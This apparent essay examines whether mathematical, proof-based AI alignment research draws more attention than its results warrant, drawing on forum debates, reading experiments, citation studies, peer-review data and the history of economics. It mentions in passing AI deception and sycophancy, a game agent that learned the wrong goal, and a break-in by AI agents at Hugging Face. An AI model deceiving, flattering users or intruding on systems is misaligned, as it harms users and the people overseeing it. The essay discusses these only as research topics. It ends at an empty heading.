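# Does mathematical formalism win more attention in AI alignment than its results justify?

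## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend. Some researchers mainly write mathematical definitions and prove theorems, while others run experiments on existing AI systems. Both groups draw on the same readers, recruits and money, and each has critics who think it takes too much.

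Critics say that mathematical work on AI alignment attracts more followers, funding and talent than its results justify, because equations look rigorous. In *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Altair (2025) described spending his days reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, and wrote that he had never felt the need for an experiment. A self-described outsider to AI safety replied by asking, if the mathematics need not bear on real AI, "why should anyone give you any money or status"? The commenter also wrote that mathematics has a "siren-like" pull on people with a taste for it, and that its air of certainty is not justified until someone shows that the model fits the problem.

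Others in the field make the opposite complaint. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice takes on a hard conceptual problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob picks an easier problem, produces tangible outputs, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. The same complaint appears within explainability research, an experimental specialty that studies why a model gives the outputs it does. *Position* (2026) surveyed conference papers and found that most proposed new methods and few offered formal definitions.

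### Formal work, empirical work and the models they concern

Most of the systems at issue are trained neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers supply examples instead of writing the model's rules, then run gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on those examples. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, explains that this is a problem for alignment because a large network has an enormous number of parameter settings that fit the examples perfectly but produce very different behaviour on other inputs. In its example, a video-game agent was trained on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end, and it learned to move right. This looked the same as learning to reach the coin until the coin was placed elsewhere.

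Formal work here means alignment research whose main product is definitions, models, theorems or proofs. Its best-known branch is agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical account of ideal reasoning and decision-making by agents and is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. A 2025 review of the field, quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), describes how the theory is meant to lead to practical use. Researchers first understand rigorously what agents are and what it would mean for one to be aligned, then find out what is impossible and what is necessary, and eventually design safe systems on that basis.

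Empirical work is alignment research whose main product is experiments or measurements on trained AI systems, or training methods tested on them. A study by the AI company Anthropic is typical in this respect. AI agents acting as researchers devised training methods to reduce ten failures, among them deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The study tested the best methods again on a model 4.5 times larger and in a longer behavioural audit. This work required a measurable score and a way to improve it, but not a definition of deception that would hold for every possible mind.

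Much research mixes the two. Sumio Watanabe's theorems about a quantity called the learning coefficient are pure mathematics, and other researchers now estimate that quantity in working neural networks. The definitions above classify such research by its main product, which leaves some cases open to dispute.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* classifies research differently, by whether people can evaluate it by experiment, by formal methods, or by neither. Formal work does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Its proofs are among the easiest things in science to check, but it is very hard to tell whether their definitions describe any agent that will ever exist. Altair concedes that researchers in agent foundations are still working out which mathematical objects are right.

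### Three claims in one

The charge combines three claims. The *attention claim* is that formal work gets a larger share of attention than its size or its results warrant. The *usefulness claim* is that formal work has less demonstrated usefulness than the alternatives. The *causal claim* is that formality itself causes the gap between attention and demonstrated usefulness.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. If formal work has delivered little but also receives little attention, the payoff claim is true, but formal work is not overrated. If formal work is overrated only because its best-known authors are famous for other reasons, the causal claim is false, and teaching readers to distrust equations would not fix the problem.

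Attention here means the paper acceptances, citations, forum votes, grants and jobs that a line of research receives. These need to be counted separately, because a style of work can be popular on a forum and nearly absent from conferences. Each measure also has its own flaws. For example, Wentworth's post received 328 points in forum votes, but a reviewer who judged it unhelpful on balance guessed that it got them by being provocative.

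Demonstrated payoff means results that someone outside the research group has used or confirmed. It has four levels, and Levine gives an example of each.

1. Someone establishes a theorem or finding. FairBot is an imaginary program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Six researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate.
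2. The result predicts or explains the behaviour of a real system. The learning coefficient measures, roughly, how plentiful the parameter settings are that fit the data almost as well as the one training found. In small networks, researchers have watched their estimates of it jump at particular moments in training, as new internal structure forms.
3. Other researchers use the result. Duclaux and colleagues took the theory behind FairBot and built a pipeline that writes machine-checked proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.
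4. The result is in use in a deployed system. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and current safety practice leans on reading that text. The people who investigated a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026 relied on such transcripts.

A result can reach a higher level without reaching the one below it. The FairBot theorem has reached level 3, use by other researchers, but not level 2, because no one has shown that it describes how any real AI system behaves. Use by fellow theorists is therefore weaker evidence than use by people who build or monitor systems, since a small community can go on using its own results for a long time. Level 1 has also become easier to reach. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a mathematician describes colleagues alarmed by daily news of amateurs who ask a chatbot for a career-making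 theorem and get one. A proof alone is now weaker evidence of effort or judgement than it used to be.

### Demonstrated and expected payoff

Critics usually judge a line of research by the benefit it has demonstrated, while defenders usually judge it by its expected benefit, which is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the value of success. The expected benefit can be high even when no benefit has been demonstrated.

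Whether formal work gets too much attention can depend on whether its possible future results count, as an example with invented numbers shows. A formal line of research gets 20% of the attention and has produced results worth 1 unit, while an empirical line gets 80% and has produced 19 units. The formal line has produced 5% of the results, so it gets four times the attention a proportional rule would give it. But if it also has a 5% chance of a success worth 1,000 units, that chance has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, which brings the formal line's total to 51.

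| | Line A (formal) | Line B (empirical) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 20% | 80% |
| Demonstrated payoff | 1 unit | 19 units |
| Share of demonstrated payoff | 5% | 95% |
| Payoff including the 5% chance | 51 units | 19 units |
| Share of payoff including the chance | 73% | 27% |

Line A, overrated by a factor of four on its record, now gets less than a third of the attention its prospects would justify. A chance far below 5% would also reverse the verdict, since with these numbers line A breaks even at 0.375%, or about 1 in 270. At 1 in 1,000 it is overrated again, by a factor of about two. Nobody can distinguish between those two probabilities for a research programme that has yet to succeed.

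The example is also unfair to line B, which may have a large success of its own ahead. Give B a 20% chance of the same 1,000 units and A's share of the total falls to 19%, almost exactly its share of attention. So a defender of formal work needs more than a long shot at a great prize. The defender has to argue that the empirical route to the same prize is not much more likely to work, and many do argue this, on the ground that experiments on today's models may reveal little about far more capable ones. (Proportional shares are only a rule of thumb in any case. A funder should care about what the next grant would buy, which may differ a good deal from the average.)

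The exchange under Altair's post concerns the same arithmetic. The critical reader warned of a selection effect: people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and never hear about the rest. Another commenter replied that most experiments are discarded too, and that base rates leave out the value of successes such as Turing machines and information theory. The reply is right as arithmetic, and a low success rate cannot settle the matter. But a list of famous successes does not establish the probability of success either, because it omits the number of attempts. The critic added that the successful theories succeeded after scientists had tested them against experiments and repaired them. Altair sees no present use for that step.

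### What else could produce a gap

Even a clear gap between attention and results would not show that mathematics caused it, because formal and empirical alignment work differ in several other ways, each of which could produce such a gap.

One factor is age. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI commonly presented alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. Formal work was therefore prominent before there were capable language models to experiment on, and older papers have had longer to gather citations and to produce useful results. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the papers accepted at ten AI conferences and found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282,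 while the number on agent foundations barely changed, from six to about eight.

The size of the research group matters because five people produce less than five hundred. A fair comparison divides both attention and results by full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the amount of work done by one full-time person. Otherwise, the totals will favour whichever side has more staff.

The effect of a researcher's fame is harder to remove. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) calls Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the most respected alignment researcher in most circles. It credits him with useful conceptual work but dismisses his current programme as an attempt to solve alignment "via galaxy-brained math proofs". Christiano had also led the alignment team at OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. Given his reputation, any attention the programme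 draws may have little to do with the proofs.

Theorems can also take a long time to find a use. Defenders of formal work often cite general relativity, as one commenter did under the forum post *PSA* (2026). Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and a detector registered them in 2015. Another commenter replied that general relativity is the well-known exception, and that new sciences have usually grown by trial and error, with theory following. The example supports patience less than it seems to, because Einstein's theory also accounted for a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit almost at once. A theory can wait a long time for its main confirmation and still be partly confirmed early, and it is reasonable to ask for some early confirmation from formal alignment work.

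The choice of denominator may be the most likely of these to mislead, because the same few theorists can be a leading share of a narrowly defined field and a negligible share of a broad one. Silva counts 37 agent foundations papers, which make up 1.7% of the 2,182 safety papers in the sample and about 0.05% of all 69,290 papers. The count leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, and Silva's scheme files learning theory under general machine learning, so mathematics like Watanabe's could be left out of "safety" altogether. *PSA* reserves the word "alignment" for direct attempts to align superintelligent AI and concludes that almost nobody works on it, so ARC's few theorists figure prominently on its list. A commenter who rates ARC's theory highly, and thinks that others "predictably" underrate such foundational work, nevertheless rejects the definition and puts the number of people doing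 direct alignment work at a few hundred.

### What would count as evidence

The attention claim can be tested by choosing a baseline in advance, such as formal work's share of researchers, and comparing it with formal work's share of attention. If formal work accounts for 5% of the researchers but receives 15% of the citations, votes, grants or jobs, and the difference persists among papers of the same age, that would support the claim. Shares at or below 5% would count against it. The most likely outcome is that formal work is ahead on some measures and behind on others, and anyone making the claim would then have to specify whose attention they mean.

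Testing the payoff claim requires sampling formal and empirical results from the same years and counting how many reached each level per FTE. The claim is supported if formal results mostly stop at level 1, as proved theorems, while empirical results get used by others or in deployed systems. It is weakened if formal results explain real systems about as often as empirical ones do, or if empirical findings tend to fail to hold outside the models that produced them.

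Altair would object to the test because he thinks current AI models do not display the phenomenon he studies, so experiments on them cannot inform his theory. But his critic pointed out that humans and present-day models are both agents to some degree, and if a theory doesn't apply to either, there is no reason to trust it about the systems in between. The objection also leaves the theory's expected payoff without support. A partial success on a weaker system, a prediction stated beforehand, or a record of similar bets that succeeded could make the estimated odds better than a guess.

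The causal claim is the hardest to test, because the mathematics has to vary while everything else stays constant. Experiments that show readers the same research with and without equations come closest. Outside the laboratory, one can compare formal and informal work by the same author, or check a funder's stated reasons, as with the grants to MIRI, for motives other than the mathematics. One can also look at recruitment. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* asked whether the old strategy of attracting people with neat mathematical puzzles had ever produced a committed researcher or useful work. If it had attracted many people but produced little useful work, that would support the claim. Evidence against the claim would include a gap in attention between formal and informal work that disappears when comparing equally famous authors or papers of the same age, or a finding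 that equations put off more readers than they attract.

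## How readers judge mathematics they cannot check

If mathematics itself wins attention for alignment research, it must do so by changing how readers judge the work. In the usual account, a reader cannot verify a proof because checking it would take days or training the reader lacks. But the reader can see that the proof is difficult, infers that its author is capable, and then assumes that the work is useful too.

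Both inferences are reasonable up to a point. People are good at guessing expertise from small signs. Dubourg and colleagues (2025) found that even participants who knew little about a subject could infer how knowledgeable someone was from a single thing that person knew. Usefulness is harder to infer, since an able mathematician can prove a difficult theorem about a model that describes nothing real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty correlates with ability at 0.5, and ability with usefulness at 0.4. If difficulty is related to usefulness only through ability, then in a simple linear model the two correlate at only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A reader who rates the work as highly as its author will therefore tend to overrate the work.

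*The Guru Effect* (Sperber, 2010) gives a general explanation for this kind of overrating. Readers normally treat obscure writing as a fault, but they often judge an intellectual guru's writing profound because they have failed to grasp it. Sperber attributes this to trust, since readers who already regard the author as an authority expect the text to be worth the effort and take its difficulty as a sign of depth. The effect can grow as it spreads, because each admirer gives other people another reason to admire, whether or not anyone has understood the text. On this account, obscurity amplifies an existing reputation, so an unknown author might gain little from using equations.

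A direct test did not support the model. In the second of two experiments, Martin, Summerville and Wickline (2017, *Persuasion and Pragmatics*) found that a more credible source produced more favourable attitudes towards messages on which people had no strong views, but the difficulty of the text had no significant effect. Equations may still affect readers differently from difficult text in general.

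### Eriksson's experiment

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested the effect of equations specifically. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that his new colleagues admired mathematics they did not understand. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, and paid them $0.50 each for about five minutes' work. All reported a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, the rest a doctorate) and experience of reading research.

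Every participant read two real abstracts from well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the effect of a criminal record on black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of the foraging abstract for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and to the end of the job-seeker abstract for the other half. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Eriksson then subtracted each participant's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one. Because each abstract was the altered one for half the participants, a general preference for one of them could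 not produce the result.

The meaningless equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect varied a good deal by field of degree. The intervals in the last column follow from Eriksson's means, standard deviations and group sizes.

| Field of degree | Participants | Mean gain from the equation (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
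| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson concluded that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The data support this for the first three fields, where even the top of the interval is a small gain. They are inconclusive for medicine, which had only 16 participants and an interval that includes both zero and the gain found in the humanities. Experience of reading research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

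Eriksson noted that he had not tested why the equation did not sway the technical group, and that something other than mathematical training might explain it. He pointed to a similar pattern in a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Eriksson's participants also rated how important and interesting the research was, but the published results cover only its overall quality. The experiment therefore shows that an equation can raise a reader's opinion of the quality of research, but leaves open whether it makes the research seem more important or interesting. There seems to be no published replication, which is a serious weakness for a single online study whose main conclusion rests on differences between subgroups.

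### What it predicts for alignment

Most people who read alignment research have a technical education. At face value, Eriksson's result predicts that equations alone will not impress them.

However, such readers could easily spot the nonsense in his experiment, because it was one line of algebra with undefined symbols. A machine-learning engineer who knows calculus and statistics may be unable to check the proof that two FairBots cooperate, which depends on a branch of logic about what can be proved about proofs. If Eriksson's technical group was not swayed because its members could evaluate the equation, such readers should be swayed by mathematics outside their training. If the group was not swayed because its members see equations every day, unfamiliar mathematics should not sway them either. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show engineers the same alignment paper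 with and without a proof from an unfamiliar field.

Donors and policy staff without technical degrees are more like the participants whom the equation impressed. They rarely read proofs, but they may consult someone who can follow them, as one funder did before a 2017 grant to MIRI.

Technical readers could also be drawn to mathematics because they enjoy it. The commenter who called it "siren-like" had in mind people with a taste for it, who presumably follow at least some of what they read. Eriksson's design could not detect this effect, because the equation he used was meaningless and gave readers nothing to enjoy. Such a bias would be strongest among the best-trained readers, which is the opposite of the pattern he found, and teaching people more mathematics would not reduce it.

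### Equation-heavy papers and their citations

Studies of citations appear to contradict the idea that equations impress readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. They counted the equations set on separate lines and the citations each paper had received by May 2011. Each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations, so two additional equations per page would correspond to about half as many citations (0.72 × 0.72).

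The drop in citations came from non-theoretical papers, which cited a paper 35% less for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers showed no general decline, and they tended to cite long, equation-dense papers more. A citing paper counted as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model" in a suitable sense, a rough test that classified 84.5% of a sample correctly. Equations in an appendix had no detectable effect.

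Several biologists and statisticians wrote to the journal to object. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, let the effect vary by journal and found that citations rose with equation density in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than the others. He also suggested that biologists might be less interested in theory than in experiments, which could be rational if most proposed theories are wrong. A dislike of equations and a lack of interest in their subject would look the same in citation data. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, added that papers stripped of their equations might be unintelligible even to experts, and that citations are a poor measure of understanding. His example was the paper describing BLAST, a tool for searching genetic sequences. The paper had 32,000 citations,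 although BLAST users commonly misread the tool's statistics.

Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed readers. They described a model of malaria immunity that they had once expressed entirely in analogies, had since been unable to formalise, and considered essentially useless for further research. This is a fair point in favour of formal work generally, because others can extend or refute a precise claim more easily than a suggestive one. In *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane* (2012), Fawcett and Higginson asked for more explanation rather than fewer equations.

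Researchers disagree about whether equations reduce citations among physicists, who use mathematics constantly. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, looked at papers in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, and argued that citation counts vary too much to attribute the differences to mathematics. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, ran their own statistical model on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page, or 8% among papers with fewer than 100 citations. In *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (2016), Kollmer and colleagues maintained that the data were too noisy and that a correlation would not establish a cause anyway.

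Higginson and Fawcett make the stronger statistical argument. Widely scattered data can still contain a real average trend, and their opponents had compared graphs without fitting a model. But the critics are right about causation. Kollmer told Physics World, for *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016), that theoretical and experimental areas might differ in how many people work in them. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder similarly argued on her blog Backreaction (2016) that a paper with few words per equation is written for readers who already know the formalism, so it has a smaller audience and gets fewer citations even if no reader is afraid of equations.

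Equations can both impress readers and reduce a paper's citations, because people can rate research without having to use it. Eriksson's participants gave their opinions after only a few minutes. A scientist usually cites a paper because it bears on other work, and that connection is hard to see if the paper is unreadable. Eriksson also added just one equation to an abstract that was otherwise easy to follow, whereas a biology paper dense with equations may have little explanation between them.

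Peer review could connect the two findings more closely. Citation studies generally include only published papers. If reviewers accept some weak papers because the mathematics impresses them, published papers with many equations would be worse on average than those without, and later readers would cite them less. This is speculative, but low citation counts do not rule out a bias in favour of mathematics during review. In alignment, forum votes resemble Eriksson's ratings in that they take almost no effort, so formal work could do well on votes and badly on citations for the same reason.

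### Theorems at peer review in machine learning

Reviewers in machine learning are technically trained, and many of them also read alignment research. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) borrowed the term "mathiness" from Paul Romer, who had used it to criticize his own field, economics. It means mathematics that looks rigorous but is only loosely tied to the claims it is supposed to support. They wrote that more equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher. As part of their evidence, Lipton recalled an experienced colleague telling him, early in his doctorate, that a paper needed more equations. Steinhardt conceded that one of his own papers discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had limited relevance to the proposed algorithm but might make the paper seem deeper.

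Lipton and Steinhardt were especially critical of "spurious theorems", which lend authority to experimental results without supporting the paper's main claims. Their example was the paper in which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Adam became one of the standard methods for training neural networks. Kingma and Ba reported good experimental results and also offered a theorem on convergence for convex problems, in which any point lower than all its neighbours is also the lowest point overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem would have had little bearing on Adam's main use even if it had been correct. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was flawed and constructed simple convex problems on which Adam converges to a poor solution.

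Researchers kept using Adam because it worked. The method reached payoff level 4 (use in deployed systems), but its theorem as originally stated fell short of level 1. The case shows that a false proof can pass review and remain in a very widely read paper for years. It doesn't show whether the theorem helped get the paper accepted, since the experiments may have been enough.

Machine-learning researchers know the complaint well enough to joke about it. The spoof paper *From Zero to Hero* (2023) presents an algorithm that needlessly complicates a paper's equations so that conferences will accept the paper.

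More systematic evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. *SnapJudge* (2026), which mainly presents a detector for AI-written mathematical text, compared submissions containing at least one marked proof with those containing none. Submissions with proofs received significantly higher review scores every year from 2020 to 2026. Their acceptance rate was also higher every year, and the difference was significant in every year but 2021. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) found more mathematics in accepted papers than in rejected ones at a major language-processing conference, but this evidence is weaker because it rests on a few hand-picked phrases.

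If theorems sway reviewers, we would expect these correlations, but they have other possible explanations. Papers with proofs are concentrated in certain research areas, and reviewers and organisers treat some areas differently from others. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that, among ICLR papers with the same scores, the acceptance rate for one topic could be up to eight times that for another. Papers with proofs may also be better. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) found that machine-learning papers with a moderate number of equations, up to about five per page, took less time to reproduce independently than papers with none. A reviewer who prefers a paper with some mathematics may therefore be rewarding something useful to other researchers. Proofs may also be more common in carefully prepared papers. *What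 Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that clearer writing, balanced visual presentation and earlier submission were all associated with higher acceptance. An early submission date is unlikely to impress reviewers, so its link with acceptance more likely reflects how well prepared the paper was.

ICLR reviewers give separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. In principle, these scores could show whether a proof raises only the soundness score, as it should if it establishes only correctness, or the contribution score too. However, *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), which analysed 150,634 of these reviews, points out that the same reviewer gives all the scores, so one overall impression can drive them all. An experiment would avoid this problem by giving reviewers the same paper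 with and without its theorem, but no one seems to have run it.

### How far experts agree about safety proposals

Readers rely more on surface features when the substance is hard to judge. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well people and AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

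The human figure is more relevant here. It implies that a qualified person would disagree with the experts' choice on nearly a quarter of the pairs. That is fair agreement on a question that only future research can settle, but it leaves plenty of room for a proof or a famous name to influence the choice.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated reviewers' scores moving closer together during discussion without any new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the list of accepted papers got worse. Likewise, alignment experts who shared a taste for mathematics would agree about formal proposals but could all be overrating them.

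### What a proof reveals about its author now

A proof used to be good evidence of ability because few people could produce one. AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated specialists for decades, which can weaken that evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of able researchers and 10% of weaker ones could once produce a certain kind of proof. A reader who starts with even odds that an author is able should raise that probability to 86% after seeing such a proof. If AI assistance raises the two figures to 90% and 60%, the probability after seeing the proof is only 60%.

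It has become easier to check whether a proof is correct. When an author supplies a version that a computer can check, readers no longer have to follow the argument or trust its author, though they still need to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means. If Adam's inventors had been able to submit their convergence theorem in this form, the check would have exposed the error before publication. It would not have shown that the theorem's convexity assumption fails for neural networks. Similarly, a computer can confirm that a theorem in formal alignment work follows from its definitions, but the theorem's value depends mostly on whether those definitions fit real AI systems.

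Good judgement in choosing definitions and problems has therefore become a better sign of ability, relative to skill in proving things, but it is much harder for outsiders to see. An author who explains in plain words why a definition is right, and what observation would show it to be wrong, helps readers judge the work more than another page of proof would.

Readers may be slow to adjust. The advantage that *SnapJudge* found for papers with proofs persisted at ICLR 2026, but those papers were submitted in autumn 2025, before most of the recent AI proofs. Reviewers also have less time for checking. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the number of papers under review grew eightfold between 2023 and 2027. They also report that through 2025 a growing share scored near the acceptance cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome, so even a slight preference for proofs could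 change many decisions. The first reviews for ICLR 2027, which came in by early November 2026, should offer an early indication of whether reviewers still give proofs the same credit.

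## Economics: how mathematical theory rose and then lost ground

A slight preference for mathematics among reviewers matters more if the people it favours later become reviewers, teachers and employers. Economics is a good field in which to look for this effect, because economists have counted their own equations for decades and argued about them for even longer. Mathematical theory came to dominate the field's leading journals after the Second World War, but it has lost much of that dominance since the 1980s.

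### Pages, people and missing data

Gerard Debreu (1991), who had won the Nobel prize in economics for mathematical theory, measured the rise of mathematics in economics in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. In 1940, fewer than 3% of the refereed pages in the *American Economic Review* contained any mathematics, and it was rudimentary. Fifty years later the figure was nearly 40%, and the mathematics was more elaborate. In 13 leading American departments, the share of professors who were Fellows of the Econometric Society, which promotes mathematical and statistical methods, rose from under 1% to almost half. The number of Fellows grew ninefold over the same period, which explains part of the increase but not most of it.

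Counting articles instead of pages gives higher figures, because an article with a single equation counts as mathematical. According to Exploring Economics, an educational website, the share of articles using algebra in the *American Economic Review* and the *Economic Journal* rose from 10% in 1930 to 75% in 1980.

Wassily Leontief objected more to the lack of facts than to the equations. He had won a Nobel prize for input-output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from every other. In a 1982 letter to *Science*, he sorted the articles in the *American Economic Review* by type. Mathematical models without any data made up 50% of articles from 1972 to 1976 and 54% from 1977 to 1981, while only one or two in a hundred used data their authors had gathered. Theodore Morgan repeated the count for 1982 to 1986 and found 42%, compared with 12% in a physics journal. In the letter, which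 *Academic Economics* (2022) reprints at length, Leontief blamed senior professors for the state of the field, which he thought would last as long as they controlled the training and promotion of younger colleagues.

### What graduate students thought would bring success

Debreu partly agreed with Leontief about why mathematical economics had spread. He listed many of its achievements, but wrote that its intellectual successes explained the spread "only partly". Referees and hiring committees judge by their own values, and an ambitious theorist who thinks they admire mathematical sophistication will supply it. Economists who cannot read the work have to let specialists evaluate it, and so they also accept the specialists' idea of what is worth doing. Debreu's testimony carries more weight than a critic's because he had gained as much from this system as anyone.

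In 1987 David Colander and Arjo Klamer published a survey of 212 economics graduate students at six leading American universities. Of these students, 57% said excellence in mathematics was very important for professional success, while 3% said the same of a thorough knowledge of the economy.

A Canadian version of the survey suggests that students distinguished between what would get them a job and what would make them good economists, rather than simply considering mathematics the better preparation. Grubel (1991), in *The Making of Canadian Economists*, collected 158 questionnaires from 17 universities and scored the answers on a scale that effectively ran from 2 to 4. Students gave mathematics and model building 3.42 for getting ahead quickly, and knowledge of the economy and its history 2.73. But they agreed slightly more strongly that economists need history and institutions to be effective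 (3.2) than that mathematical modelling is essential for understanding economics (3.0). Only 24% of the students who received the questionnaire returned it, though the respondents were not especially disgruntled, since 87% said they would definitely or probably choose graduate school again.

The American survey led the American Economic Association to set up a commission, which recommended sweeping changes to graduate courses. Times Higher Education described the departments' response as silence. But when Colander repeated the survey in the early 2000s, the share calling mathematics very important had fallen to 30%. The share saying the same of knowledge of the economy had risen only to 9%, while the share for skill in empirical research had roughly doubled, to 30%.

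### Who gains when mathematics is required

Grubel and Boland (1986), in *On the Efficient Use of Mathematics in Economics*, explained the growth of mathematics through economists' incentives. Mathematics takes years to learn, and the skill is worth more if journals and departments require it. Economists who have learned it therefore gain by requiring it of others when they become editors, referees and members of hiring committees. Students respond by studying more mathematics and less history and institutions, so the next generation of referees has even more reason to keep the requirement. As a result, economists use more mathematics than they would if their only aim were to understand the economy.

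The two economists also surveyed their colleagues. The 250 who replied generally thought that journals contained too much mathematics, and only a minority rejected the idea that an interest group was at work. This is weak evidence for the theory, because economists who had not learned the mathematics also stood to benefit if it became less necessary, and an opinion poll cannot establish how much mathematics would be best.

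Grubel (2016) recounts the main objection, made by George Stigler, another Nobel laureate. Stigler argued that no cartel could last because universities compete with one another and their graduates have to find jobs, so a department that taught useless mathematics would lose out to one that taught something better. This would be convincing if outsiders could readily tell good economics from bad. But academic economists mainly judge one another's work, and competition for their approval may reproduce their tastes.

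The overproduction may have arisen without anyone pursuing a group interest. Sutter, in *Markets, the Firm, and the Economics Profession*, pointed out that academics rarely pay one another for help. An economist who needs a difficult proof cannot easily buy one, so the department hires someone who can produce it. As such hires change the faculty, the curriculum changes too. Sutter's account explains the same facts as Grubel's but assumes less deliberate pursuit of group interest.

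Grubel also offers his own career as evidence. In the 1970s he and Peter Lloyd used words and diagrams to write about countries that export and import the same kinds of goods. He says that Paul Krugman later reached nearly the same conclusions with mathematical models, and Krugman won the Nobel prize in 2008. This is close to the comparison needed to test the causal claim, in which the ideas stay the same and only the mathematics varies. But Grubel is not a neutral judge of how similar the ideas were, and Krugman's models may have won more attention because they were more useful to trade theorists, who could extend them.

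### Equations and prizes

The most direct study of equations and economists' careers is *The use of mathematics in economics* (Espinosa, Rondon and Romero, 2012), which counts the equations, tables of statistical results and mathematical appendices in articles by 438 economists. The economists were Nobel laureates, winners of six other major honours, and randomly chosen faculty at the top 20 departments who had won none of these.

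| Group | Economists | Mean equations per paper | Undergraduate degree in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates | 64 | 50 | 33% |
| Winners of other honours | 205 | 39 | 22% |
| Faculty without these honours | 169 | 79 | 17% |

Economists without honours used the most equations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if equations alone brought prestige. This is partly because they were younger on average and papers had become more mathematical, but the pattern largely survived adjustment for decade of birth and other characteristics. But among people who had already won some honour, those who used more equations were more likely to have a Nobel prize as well. Espinosa and colleagues suggest that mathematics helps a good idea spread but cannot replace one. Even this is uncertain, because when they matched similar scholars, the difference between laureates and other prizewinners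 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The study has no measure of ability and, as its authors accept, shows only correlations. More importantly here, everyone in the comparison group already held a senior post at a top department, so the study cannot show whether equations help people get such posts. That is where Debreu, Leontief and Grubel all located the problem. Another result does fit their complaint. In most of the comparisons, economists whose papers had more statistical tables were less likely to win honours.

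### A theorem that undid its own theory's ambitions

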